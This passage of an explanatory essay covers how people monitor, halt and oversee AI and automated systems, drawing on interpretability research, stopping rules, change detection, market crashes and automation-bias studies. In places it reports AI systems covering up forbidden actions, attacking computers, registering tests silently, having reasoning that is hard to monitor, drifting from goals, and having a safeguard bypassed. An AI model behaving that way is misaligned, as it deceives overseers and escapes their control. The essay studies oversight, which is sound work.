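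### How well can researchers read AI models?

Proofs and limits of this kind mostly work without examining the inside of the model. Interpretability researchers try to understand what happens there. They study the model's neurons, which are small units of calculation. Each neuron produces a number, called an activation, as the model processes a piece of text.

Scott Alexander's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* (2026) describes how interpretability researchers' hopes rose and fell. They first looked for neurons that each stood for one concept, such as cats, and found hardly any. In 2023 they had more success with combinations of neurons, which they called features and trained other programs to list. By 2025 the features looked much less clear. Teams that mapped the same model got different lists, and a feature labelled "God" also responded to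 text that was vaguely awe-inspiring or had nothing to do with religion. For practical jobs such as detecting lies, simpler methods generally worked as well as features.

Two leading interpretability teams have since changed direction. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to practical problems on which it could measure progress. A year later, Lindsey (2026) reported a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. His team used to aim for a full account of the mechanisms inside a model, which has proved difficult to achieve. It now favours work that could improve safety immediately or within about 18 months.

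One of Lindsey's reasons is that an easier source of information may be disappearing. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people or other programs can read it. But Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic also has more incidents to explain, including AI systems that attacked real computers and tried to cover up forbidden actions.

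The most promising tools translate a model's activations into ordinary sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a model to describe a set of activations in words and another copy to rebuild the activations from the description alone. If the rebuilt activations are close to the originals, the description must have carried much of the information. When Anthropic used the method on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions indicated that the model had sometimes registered that it was being tested, although its written output did not mention this.

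The training rewards descriptions that help to rebuild the numbers, even if some of their details are wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their findings with other methods. Anthropic already uses tools of this kind in some of the monitors on its working models, but Lindsey's team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, thinks researchers gave up on single neurons too early (*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, 2026). He helped to produce some of the evidence that neurons mix unrelated concepts, but now believes that he and others misread it. One neuron in a language model began by detecting the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might conclude that it responded to unrelated things. From preliminary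 checks of the model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of neuron poles (a neuron's positive and negative activations, counted separately) have one main function. He puts the share that nobody yet understands at 2 to 4 per cent.

In 2023 a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7 per cent of neurons. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything* (2026), welcomes the new work but objects that the two figures measure different things, so interpretability has not risen from 1.7 to 90 per cent. Cammarata calls his account a working hypothesis and says that the number depends on what counts as one job. Even if he is right, knowing what most neurons do falls short of knowing what the model will do, just as a list of every employee's duties would not tell an investor what a company will decide next year.

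Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested whether single neurons are useful in practice. The neurons they selected generally detected harmful text better than keyword searches did, but usually worse than a classifier trained on labelled examples, even though the classifier does not explain what is happening inside the model.

### Explaining a machine and predicting it

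People can often predict how a machine will behave even when they cannot explain it. *The Beauty of Something Grown* (2026), an essay on Cammarata's findings, compares AI models to steam engines, which people used for a long time before thermodynamics explained them.

Ashby gave a more exact example. In one box, an input axle turns a heavy wheel through a spring, and the wheel drags through liquid. In another, a voltage drives a current through a coil, a resistor and a capacitor. If an engineer chooses the right values for the parts, the same inputs give the same outputs in both boxes, and nobody could tell the covered boxes apart by testing them. An engineer who wants to know what the wheel will do can therefore watch the circuit. But Ashby warned that such a match may hold only over a certain range. If somebody twists the axle hard enough, the spring will break, which an engineer could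 foresee by looking inside the box but not by watching the circuit.

Tests of AI models have the same limitation. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) acknowledges that nobody can test a model in every situation it might meet, so the company relies on samples. Models may also behave differently when they detect a test. OpenAI studied models that often reason about what a test is looking for, and found that they respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. This surprised the company, because the usual worry is that models behave better when tested. But the models with better test scores tended to do better in real use, so tests like these can help a designer choose the safer of two models, even if they mispredict how often that model will ignore a warning.

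A model's behaviour can also mislead people about what it can do. Designers sometimes try to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, such as how to attack computer networks, and then test it with questions. Shone and Dunlap looked inside models treated this way and found that most of the methods they examined seem to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. A regulator who has only the test scores might approve a model whose users can recover the knowledge later.

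How much understanding control requires depends on the intervention. Someone who sees an AI system deleting a customer's files can halt it without knowing why it is doing so. Restricting the system takes more understanding, because its operator has to know which actions are dangerous. To correct it, the designer has to know the cause or have a replacement that is known to work. Airlines could fix the A320s by going back to the L103+ computer. To do that, they had to know which part was at fault, but not whether the Sun or a cosmic ray had triggered the fault.

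### Collingridge's dilemma

Governors decide about whole technologies, usually with less technical knowledge than designers have. They can wait to see what a technology does, but David Collingridge of the University of Aston in Britain described the problem with waiting in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but do not know what its effects will be. By the time they know, it has become hard to change. Edge's *The Collingridge Dilemma* describes this as a trade-off between knowing a technology's impact and being able to influence it.

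Better forecasting would not remove the difficulty. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a technology's effects become evident only as people build it, sell it and fit it into their economic and social lives. Much of the process that reveals these effects also makes the technology hard to change. When cars were new, officials worried about the dust they raised on untarred roads. Nobody could observe how cars would change cities until cities had been rebuilt around them. Weizenbaum's old computer systems are a smaller example, since an organisation learned their faults by depending on them.

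AI fits the dilemma imperfectly. A company that runs a model on its own computers can change or withdraw it everywhere at once, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5 within days of its release. That is much easier than rebuilding a city, though it still hurts customers who have arranged their work around the model. A company that lets people download its model cannot recall the copies. Knowledge also goes out of date quickly, because each new model may behave differently from the last. OpenAI notes that a test that seemed realistic to one generation of models may be obviously artificial to the next. The people governing AI may therefore still know too little about it long after it has become hard to give up.

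Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, hopes to get the knowledge earlier. He has written that nobody can stop the progress of AI but that people can steer it, and that interpretability might succeed before models become overwhelmingly powerful. Collingridge's own remedy was to need less knowledge. He advised governments to prefer decisions that are easy to correct, where people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, the mistake does little damage in the meantime, and they can reverse the decision at little expense. He also wanted governments to keep alternatives available so that they would have something to go back to.

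A hospital could follow this advice when it buys an AI system that summarises patients' records. It might start with two wards and have doctors check a sample of summaries each week. It could also keep the old software installed and make sure staff stay in practice at writing summaries themselves. The hospital would not need to know how the model works or foresee every error. These precautions would take staff time, and if the system turned out to be excellent, patients on the other wards would have waited for it unnecessarily.

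The remedy is much less useful when mistakes take a long time to show. Asbestos usually causes cancer decades after people breathe it in, so a careful two-year trial in a few buildings would have found nothing wrong. The remedy is useless for the machine that worried Wiener most, since a government that has let a computer start a nuclear war cannot go back to the old system. For decisions like these, governors need the knowledge beforehand, or a good reason to go ahead without it.

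## When should a running system be halted?

Someone in charge of a running machine seldom knows whether it is about to do serious harm. They may have only a warning light, an odd reading or a customer's complaint, and they must decide whether to risk halting the machine unnecessarily or let it run and risk a loss.

### Weighing the loss against the cost of a halt

Suppose a company suspects a fault in one of its systems. If the fault is real and the system keeps running, the company will lose $400 million. Halting the system for an inspection would prevent the whole loss, but it would cost $2 million whether or not there is a fault. The figures are invented.

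| | Fault | No fault |
|---|---|---|
| Halt | lose $2 million | lose $2 million |
| Keep running | lose $400 million | lose nothing |

If the probability of a fault is p, keeping the system running costs p × $400 million on average. That is more than $2 million when p is above 0.5 per cent, or 1 in 200. In general, the company should halt the system if

probability of serious harm × loss averted by halting > cost of halting.

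An operator who is 99 per cent sure that nothing is wrong should therefore halt this system. A halt would have to cost $200 million to justify waiting until a fault was more likely than not, which is the standard many people would want.

The rule depends on how much loss the halt would prevent, which may be much less than the total loss. If half the money is already lost, a halt saves at most $200 million and the threshold doubles to 1 per cent. A halt therefore prevents the most loss at the beginning, when there is usually the least evidence that it is needed.

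The rule also works with averages, so a company that would go bankrupt from a $400 million loss has reason to halt at a lower probability than the rule sets. The rule also treats the choice as now or never, although an operator can often wait and reassess. Waiting makes sense if new information could change the decision and the machine can do little harm in the meantime.

### Why most alarms are false

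To use the rule, the operator needs a probability. Suppose the system has a fault in 1 hour of every 10,000. An alarm sounds in 99 per cent of the hours with a fault, but also in 1 per cent of the hours without one. Over a million hours, this gives:

| | Alarm sounds | Alarm silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| No fault | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,098 | 989,902 | 1,000,000 |

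Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms are real, or about 1 in 100, even though the alarm is 99 per cent accurate. Hours without a fault are so much more common than hours with one that false alarms in just a small share of them outnumber the real alarms.

At a threshold of 0.5 per cent, a 1 in 100 chance is enough to justify a halt, so the company should halt the system every time the alarm sounds. Over the million hours, the halts would cost about $20 billion and prevent losses of about $40 billion. If each halt cost $10 million, the threshold would be 2.5 per cent, and the alarm alone would not justify a halt. Halting on every alarm would cost about $101 billion to prevent the same $40 billion in losses.

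More evidence could still justify a halt. If the company installs a second alarm of the same accuracy, both will sound in about 98 of the hours with a fault and 100 of the hours without one. About half of these double alarms are real, which is enough to justify even a $10 million halt. This works only if the two alarms make their mistakes independently, so a second alarm connected to the same broken sensor would not help.

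Operators have little reason to trust the alarm in this example. An operator working full time would hear a real alarm about once every five or six years, and roughly a hundred false ones in between. Ignoring every alarm would be right 99 times in 100, but it is still the wrong policy if a halt costs $2 million, because the hundred unnecessary halts would cost about $200 million and the one missed fault would cost $400 million. However, the operator sees every unnecessary halt and may never see the loss that halting at every alarm is meant to prevent.

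Intensive-care nurses deal with far more alarms. *Impact of Alarm Fatigue on the Work of Nurses*, a systematic review, reports that up to 85 to 99 per cent of alarms are false or clinically insignificant, and that responding to alarms takes up 35 per cent of a nurse's working time. *Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management* cites research in which 70.8 per cent of alarms were valid and 15.3 per cent were false, and another study in which only 16.9 per cent correctly indicated a change in the patient or a problem with a machine. Differing definitions probably explain much of the disagreement. If a monitor correctly detects a drop in oxygen that ends within seconds and needs no treatment, researchers can count that alarm as valid or as useless. In one of the studies covered by *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses*, 93 per cent of nurses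 reported that alarm fatigue led to silencing or ignoring alarms.

Designers can help most by reducing false alarms. In the invented example, catching every fault would hardly change the odds that a given alarm is real. If the alarm sounded in only 0.1 per cent of the hours without a fault, about 1 alarm in 11 would be real, and a $10 million halt would be worthwhile. But a less sensitive alarm usually takes longer to sound when there is a fault.

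### How quickly can anyone detect a change?

An alarm based on each hour's data alone wastes information, because ten slightly bad hours in a row may be better evidence than one very bad hour. In 1954 the British statistician E. S. Page published a test, now known as CUSUM (for "cumulative sum"), that adds up evidence over time.

Suppose an AI agent processes refunds and a supervisor checks a sample of its decisions. Normally 10 per cent are wrong, and the supervisor wants to know if that rises to 50 per cent. At the higher rate, a wrong decision is five times as likely and a correct one is five-ninths as likely. A test for this change takes the natural logarithm of these ratios, so it adds 1.61 to a running total for each wrong decision and subtracts 0.59 for each correct one. If the total would fall below zero, the test sets it to zero, because otherwise months of correct decisions could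 make the total so negative that a new fault would take much longer to detect. The alarm sounds when the total passes a chosen threshold.

While the agent works normally, the total tends to fall and stays near zero. After the change, it climbs by an average of about 0.5 nats per check. This average is the divergence, which measures how much faulty behaviour differs from normal. A nat is about 1.44 of Ashby's bits.

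A lower threshold makes the test faster but causes more false alarms. In 1971 the American mathematician Gary Lorden proved a limit on how good this trade-off can be. For any test, however clever, the shortest average delay is roughly

natural logarithm of the average number of checks between false alarms ÷ divergence per check.

Lorden judged each test by its worst-case delay. *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) explains that he showed Page's test gets arbitrarily close to the lower limit on this delay as false alarms become rarer. Later work proved that no test does better than Page's by Lorden's standard at any rate of false alarms, according to *Quickest Change Detection for Unnormalized Statistical Models* (2023).

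If the supervisor accepts one false alarm in 10,000 checks, the logarithm is about 9.2. The table compares a large rise in the agent's error rate with a smaller one. Its last column multiplies the delay by the rise in the error rate.

| Error rate rises from 10% to about | Divergence per check | Shortest average delay | Extra errors before the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 nats | 18 checks | 7 |
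| 21% | 0.05 nats | 184 checks | 20 |

With one check an hour, the supervisor would detect the larger rise in less than a day and the smaller one in about eight days. The smaller rise also does more damage in that time because, although it causes fewer extra errors per check, it goes undetected for ten times as long.

Reducing false alarms from one in 100 checks to one in 10,000 only doubles the delay in detection. The supervisor gains more by improving what she measures or by checking more often. At ten checks an hour, she could detect even the smaller rise in about 18 hours.

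Real detectors can be much slower than Lorden's limit. In *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, Itkin (2026) measured how many tokens (words or pieces of words) a language model produces between starting to make things up and being detected by software. With one false alarm per 100 tokens, the limit was about 1.3 tokens. The best detector took 11 to 13 tokens, by which time the average made-up passage was over. It also caught fewer than a third of these passages, and when Itkin allowed for the ones it missed, the delay rose to 56 to 66 tokens. Most of the shortfall came from the detector's scoring, which captured less than a quarter of the divergence in the data available to it.

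### Slow drift

Page's test assumes that people know what normal behaviour looks like and that it stays the same until something goes wrong. But an AI system in use may change for many reasons. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, lists changes in what users ask, in the documents and tools a model uses, in the model itself and in the rules about what it refuses. She recommends using tests like Page's to watch for these changes. In her scheme, an alarm can prompt a step short of a halt, such as a human review, a switch to a fallback or the suspension of one feature. These steps are less disruptive than a halt, so they need less evidence.

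When a system changes gradually, its operator has to choose what to compare it with. Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, simulated groups of AI agents that learned from one another. A monitor that compared the agents with their early behaviour raised alarms when they had only learned something new. A monitor that compared them with their recent behaviour avoided these false alarms, but it missed an agent that went bad slowly enough, because its baseline shifted along with the agent. Helm and colleagues suspect that every monitor has this trade-off. An operator can use both comparisons, but someone still has to decide whether a large change since last year is learning or a fault.

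What counts as normal also differs between models. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) tuned drift alarms on one model and applied them unchanged to two others. One alarm caught only 6 of 18 drifting conversations on the first of these and 1 of 18 on the second. Another caught 11 and 16 of the 18, but it also sounded in 6 and 3 of the 12 stable conversations. On the first of the two models, it sounded in 61 per cent of drifting conversations and 50 per cent of stable ones, so it barely helped an operator distinguish them. A company that replaces its model should not assume that its old alarms still work.

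An agent may pick up goal drift from the record of the agent it replaces. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) told AI agents to maximise profit in a simulated stock market while sending them messages that urged them to favour low emissions instead. Over 30 steps, GPT-4o-mini drifted from its goal, while the newer models, mostly from 2025, held to it almost perfectly. But when newer models took over from GPT-4o-mini and could see its record, several carried on drifting. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the stock-market tests. A monitor that started at the takeover would have treated the drift as normal. Halting a drifting agent and giving its whole record to a better model may therefore not stop the drift.

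### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital, a brokerage that handled about a tenth of trading in listed US shares, had strong evidence that something was wrong but still took about 45 minutes to stop. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) describes the incident in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

In late July 2012, Knight installed new software on seven of the eight servers that sent its orders to the market, but a technician missed the eighth. That server still held an old program called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new software reused the signal that had once switched Power Peg on. Knight had also moved the function that stopped Power Peg once an order was complete, and had not retested the program. On the morning of 1 August, customers' orders switched Power Peg on, and the server kept buying and selling long after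 those orders were filled. It turned 212 orders into more than 4 million trades, and Knight lost over $460 million.

From about 8:01, before the market opened, an internal system sent Knight's staff the first warnings, 97 e-mails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. In hindsight, they pointed directly to the fault, but their value that morning would have depended partly on how often similar messages had turned out to be harmless.

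When the market opened at 9:30, senior staff saw large positions building up in an account with a limit of $2 million. The monitoring software did not display that limit, sent no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. It also could not stop new orders when an account went over its limit. The account collected positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the large positions came from.

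Knight's technicians looked for the cause while the system kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working properly. This made things worse, because those servers also held Power Peg and began to run it. The technicians could have disconnected the system without knowing what was wrong.

Knight's losses averaged about $10 million a minute. Disconnecting the system would have left some customers' orders unfilled. Suppose this had cost Knight $2 million. Counting only the next minute's losses, disconnecting would have been worthwhile if the chance of preventing them was more than 20 per cent, and staff who could see the positions growing had reason to think it was much higher. They could have kept looking for the cause afterwards. The SEC concluded that Knight needed clear guidance for its technical staff on when to disconnect a malfunctioning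 system. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight had agreed to pay a $12 million penalty.

An automatic stop linked to the $2 million limit would have worked without anyone having to diagnose the fault. Knight built up positions of about $6.65 billion, more than 3,000 times that limit. The case qualifies Wiener's view that failsafe devices are of little use against dangers nobody has recognised. Nobody at Knight had foreseen that Power Peg would come back, but a limit on positions is triggered by the growing harm, whatever its cause. Knight had such a shutdown for some strategies in one of its trading groups. After it lost nearly $7.5 million through a different error in October 2011, it changed only the system involved and did not consider whether its other systems needed similar protection.

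A limit of this kind still requires someone to have thought of the harm and found a way to measure it. Money is easy to count, but few organisations could say as readily how much an AI system had misled its users so far that day.

### The five-second pause

The crash of 6 May 2010, which reminded Doug Hill of Wiener, included an automatic five-second halt. The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures markets, reconstructed the afternoon in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

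At 2:32 p.m., with investors already nervous about Greek debt, a mutual fund group began selling $4.1 billion of E-Mini futures, contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. Its program was set to sell contracts equal to 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. High-speed traders bought many of the contracts and soon began selling them, largely to one another. This raised the trading volume, so the program sold faster. In one 14-second period, high-speed traders traded 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. Prices fell by more than 5 per cent in four and a half minutes, and waiting buy orders fell to less than 1 per cent of that morning's level.

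At 2:45:28 on 6 May 2010, the futures exchange's computers paused trading in the E-Mini. CME Group's *What Happened on May 6th?* (2010), the exchange's own account, explains how such pauses work. Many investors leave standing orders to sell if the price drops to a certain level, and one sale can lower the price enough to trigger another. If such orders would push the price outside a preset range, the system stops completing trades for a few seconds, though traders can still enter, change or cancel orders. The pause on 6 May gave buyers time to return. When trading resumed at 2:45:33, prices steadied and then began to rise.

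Nobody knew what had caused the crash when the pause began, and it took months to establish. Four days later, CME Group said its findings were inconclusive and that it had seen no sign that trading programs on its exchange had caused the crash. The next day, Bart Chilton (2010), a CFTC commissioner, wrote that regulators still had to work out what had happened. The official report appeared on 30 September.

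The pause may not have caused the recovery, because it came at the lowest price of the day, when bargains might have attracted buyers anyway. But the regulators found that selling pressure eased and buying interest grew during those five seconds, as the pause's designers intended. The pause also worked without removing the cause, since the mutual fund's program kept selling until about 2:51, while prices were rising quickly.

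Other halts made the afternoon worse. Many firms that normally stood ready to buy and sell shares had programs that stopped trading when prices moved too far. In *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* (2010), Gregg Berman, an SEC adviser, reported that these firms told investigators they could not tell whether the prices on their screens were real or the result of bad data. They could not trade on bad data, and they did not necessarily want to trade even if the prices were real. So many firms withdrew at about the same time that some shares had almost no buyers left, and trades went through at prices as low as a cent and as high as $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

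Each firm may have been right to follow the stopping rule to protect its own money. One firm's withdrawal would have done little harm, but the harm grew as others withdrew, and it fell mostly on investors who were still trying to sell. The exchange's pause, by contrast, stopped everyone from trading the E-Mini, so while it lasted nobody had to sell into a market that buyers had left.

### Deciding in advance or on the spot

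Fixing a threshold in advance removes the time to decide from Wiener's problem, because someone has already decided when to halt the system. It also spares operators from justifying an expensive halt while their managers watch. People can set the threshold calmly, test it against past data and check afterwards whether it worked. Knight's trading group with automatic shutdowns already had such a rule, so staff did not have to invent one for it under pressure.

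But a fixed threshold can be set at the wrong level. In 2010 American markets also had market-wide limits that halted trading after a fall of 10, 20 or 30 per cent. The Dow Jones index fell by about 9 per cent on 6 May, so none was triggered. Regulators then introduced a five-minute pause for any share in the S&P 500 whose price moved by 10 per cent within five minutes, and soon extended it to more shares. By October the pause had stopped trading in about a dozen shares. Berman considered the trial successful but reported broad support in the industry for a refinement that would restrict trading instead of halting it, by forbidding trades outside a price band.

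A fixed pause can also be too short. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an advisory committee thought the five-second pause had worked well on 6 May but might not be long enough if major news broke. Given time, people can tell a panic from a sensible response to a declaration of war, which a machine cannot easily do. Anyone who knows a fixed threshold can also stay just below it, as a slow attacker would, but a person may become suspicious of behaviour that breaks no rule.

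The two approaches can work together if a machine makes a short halt and people decide whether to extend it. If the company whose full halt costs $10 million could also pause the system briefly for $50,000, an engineer would have time to tell a real alarm from a false one. Over a million hours, the company would pay about $505 million for 10,098 pauses and $990 million for 99 full halts, and would still avert about $40 billion in losses. A pause is therefore easily worthwhile even for the alarm that did not justify a full halt. This works only if the engineer has useful information to examine and the system can safely stop and restart.

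### Stopping on weak evidence

The case for halting a machine early is stronger when it might do irreversible harm. Such harm is often larger, so a lower probability of it is enough to justify halting, and evidence that arrives afterward comes too late to prevent it. If people halt a machine by mistake, they can usually restart it.

Taken literally, however, the stopping rule would forbid some machines from ever running. In the example with the alarm, about 1 silent hour in 990,000 contains a fault. If a fault could do $2 trillion of damage and a halt costs $2 million, running the system for even one silent hour costs slightly more on average than halting it, so the company should never switch it on. That may be the right answer for a machine that could start a nuclear war. But it would be wrong if the true chance of a fault were ten times smaller, and nobody can estimate the chance of an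 unprecedented disaster that precisely. Anyone who wants a halt can also justify it by imagining a larger loss, because the rule doesn't limit which imagined losses count.

Unnecessary halts do harm too, and some of it is irreversible. If a hospital shuts down a useful diagnostic system because of a vague worry, doctors may miss a cancer that the system would have found. Staff also learn to ignore alarms after repeated false ones. And if weak evidence is enough to stop a system, competitors and attackers have an incentive to fabricate it.

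The US government's order against Anthropic's models in June 2026 shows how hard it can be to judge a halt from outside. According to Perez, the government pointed to a demonstrated way around the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 but published no specific finding about national security. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and already known, that other public models offered comparable capabilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. If an attacker can get the same help from another model, withdrawing one prevents little harm, however dangerous that help is. The government may have known more than it disclosed, but outsiders could not estimate how likely or how large the harm would be, so they could not tell whether the halt was justified. Access returned in stages after Anthropic trained a classifier, a program that screens requests, to block the method.

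Weak evidence supports a short halt better than a long one, because a short halt disrupts less and gives people time to gather the evidence needed to justify a longer one. But it must last long enough for them to learn something. Traders needed only seconds to recheck prices, while an engineer may need an hour to examine a server. If a fault appears only after years of use, a week's pause will produce no new evidence, and whoever ordered it will have to make the same decision again.

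## How well do people intervene when they are put in charge?

A stopping rule is useful only if someone notices the evidence and acts on it. Organisations often give this job to a person who watches an automated system and takes over when it fails. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation makes people worse at this job.

### What automation leaves for people to do

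Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate, often because they think operators are unreliable. Operators do the rest, which usually includes handling emergencies. Emergencies take more skill than normal operation, but operators who mostly watch get less practice than they used to.

Bainbridge's main examples are industrial plants. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level smoothly with a few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and corrects, so the output swings around the target. After watching for a long time without intervening, the experienced operator may perform like a beginner. If the output swings when he takes over, he can't easily tell whether the fault or his own clumsy adjustments caused it.

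The operator also has to take over without knowing what the plant has been doing. Operators who ran plants by hand would sometimes arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process. In an emergency there is no time for that. Automation can also hide an emergency as it develops. If a controller compensates for a slow leak, the readings stay normal until the controller can no longer compensate, and by then the leak may be out of control.

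If a computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does so faster, nobody can check each decision as it happens. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable. But if the company installed the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, relying on human judgement to correct it is odd. Designers could make the computer work at a pace and by methods that people can follow, though this would give up some of the benefit of automating.

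Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown wherever stopping is simple and cheap. For failures that develop within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the plant. Where people do have to take over, she suggested that they run the process by hand for a short time in every shift, or practise on a simulator. The most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators have the fewest real faults to learn from.

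The paper is mostly argument and does not measure how large these problems are. Experiments and accidents give a better idea of their size.

### Watching for rare failures

In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer that moved round a dial in regular steps and occasionally jumped twice as far. They watched for two hours and missed noticeably more of the double jumps after the first half-hour. Bainbridge cites this work to support her claim that nobody can watch effectively for more than about half an hour when little is happening. Her claim overstates his result, since his observers still caught most of the jumps. But even a quarter of the failures would be too many to miss in a power station.

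Besides getting bored, people miss a machine's failures because they are attending to other tasks. In 1993 the psychologists Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh gave volunteers a simulated cockpit in which they steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system dealt with engine faults, sometimes missing one. When the system's reliability stayed constant, the volunteers caught about a third of its failures. When its reliability kept changing, they caught about four-fifths. They caught nearly all of them when watching the engine was their only job. The volunteers had sensibly focused on the tasks that seemed to need attention, which rarely include watching a machine that nearly always works.

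Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output, or its lack of a warning, when other evidence shows it is wrong. Doing nothing because the machine gave no warning is called an omission error, and following its wrong advice is called a commission error. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured both in 1999 with students on a simple flight simulator. Every student had accurate gauges, and some also had a computer aid that announced events and recommended actions. When the aid failed to announce an event, the students who had it responded 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students without it. When the aid gave a recommendation that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time.

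Airline pilots made the same kinds of error in a related experiment. Nearly all of them shut down a healthy engine after a false fire message, although the engine's other instruments looked normal. Experience with the task evidently does not remove the bias. Gaube and colleagues point out that employers can make it worse by setting productivity targets that reward staff for accepting an AI system's outputs quickly.

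### Are people and AI better together?

These experiments focus on cases where the machine fails. To judge whether a supervisor is worth having, you also need to consider what happens when the machine is right. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95 per cent of the human-AI systems, the AI gave advice and a person made the final decision.

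The differences are given as Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores. People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, a medium to large effect. But they did worse, by 0.23, than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, so on average it would have been better to leave the decision to that one.

The result depended heavily on which of them was better. If people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46. If the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse by 0.54. Researchers in one of the studies used the same set-up for several tasks, and two of them show the contrast:

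| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% correct | 73% correct | 69% correct |
| Identifying birds | 81% correct | 73% correct | 90% correct |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If they are right, people will become less useful as supervisors as AI improves. Even a skilled reviewer can do harm when the machine is seldom wrong, because there are few errors to catch and many correct decisions to override by mistake. Suppose an AI system gets 990 of 1,000 yes-or-no decisions right. A reviewer who catches 9 of the 10 errors but wrongly overrides 5 per cent of the correct decisions removes 9 errors and adds about 50.

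She might still be worth employing if the errors she catches would have led to unnecessary surgery and the ones she adds lead only to a second scan. Accuracy scores count every error equally, so they are a poor measure of how well people prevent rare disasters.

The 106 experiments had widely varying results. They were published between January 2020 and June 2023, before today's AI systems existed. About 85 per cent of the measured effects came from tasks where people chose from a fixed list of options. In tasks where people created something, such as a text or an image, people and AI together did slightly better than either alone, but the gain could have been due to chance.

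### Does relying on AI erode skill?

Bainbridge expected people to lose skills they stop using. Colonoscopies offer a way to test this, because some doctors now perform them with AI that marks suspicious growths on the screen. A common measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

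*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland. The centres introduced AI in late 2021 and switched it on or off according to the date. In examinations done without AI, the adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4 per cent (226 of 795) in the three months before the introduction to 22.4 per cent (145 of 648) in the three months after.

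The patients in the later period were slightly younger, which would lower the rate, but the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. But the researchers did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI, so something else that changed that winter could have caused the fall. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, mentions seasonal variation and changes in the mix of patients as possible explanations. It found no other study with direct evidence that doctors lose skill by using AI. The doctors in Poland found about as many advanced adenomas per examination as before, although these were too rare for the comparison to be very informative.

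A newer trial found no loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. It counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
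|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Only the rise among inexperienced doctors while they used AI was statistically significant. Between the first and last phases, six doctors got worse, five improved and two stayed about the same.

Both results may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, but the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may therefore be temporary. The experienced Norwegian doctors may also never have relied on the AI much, since it did not help them find more polyps, in which case they would have lost little skill by using it.

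A temporary loss of skill still matters in an emergency. If an AI system fails suddenly, the doctor who takes over will have been using it that week, like the doctors in Poland.

Learning with AI may have different effects from switching to it late in a career. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared doctors who had trained with AI to doctors who had trained without it, and found that those trained with AI later performed better colonoscopies. The study included only six doctors, so the result could easily reflect individual differences between them rather than their training.

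### Why pilots rarely go around

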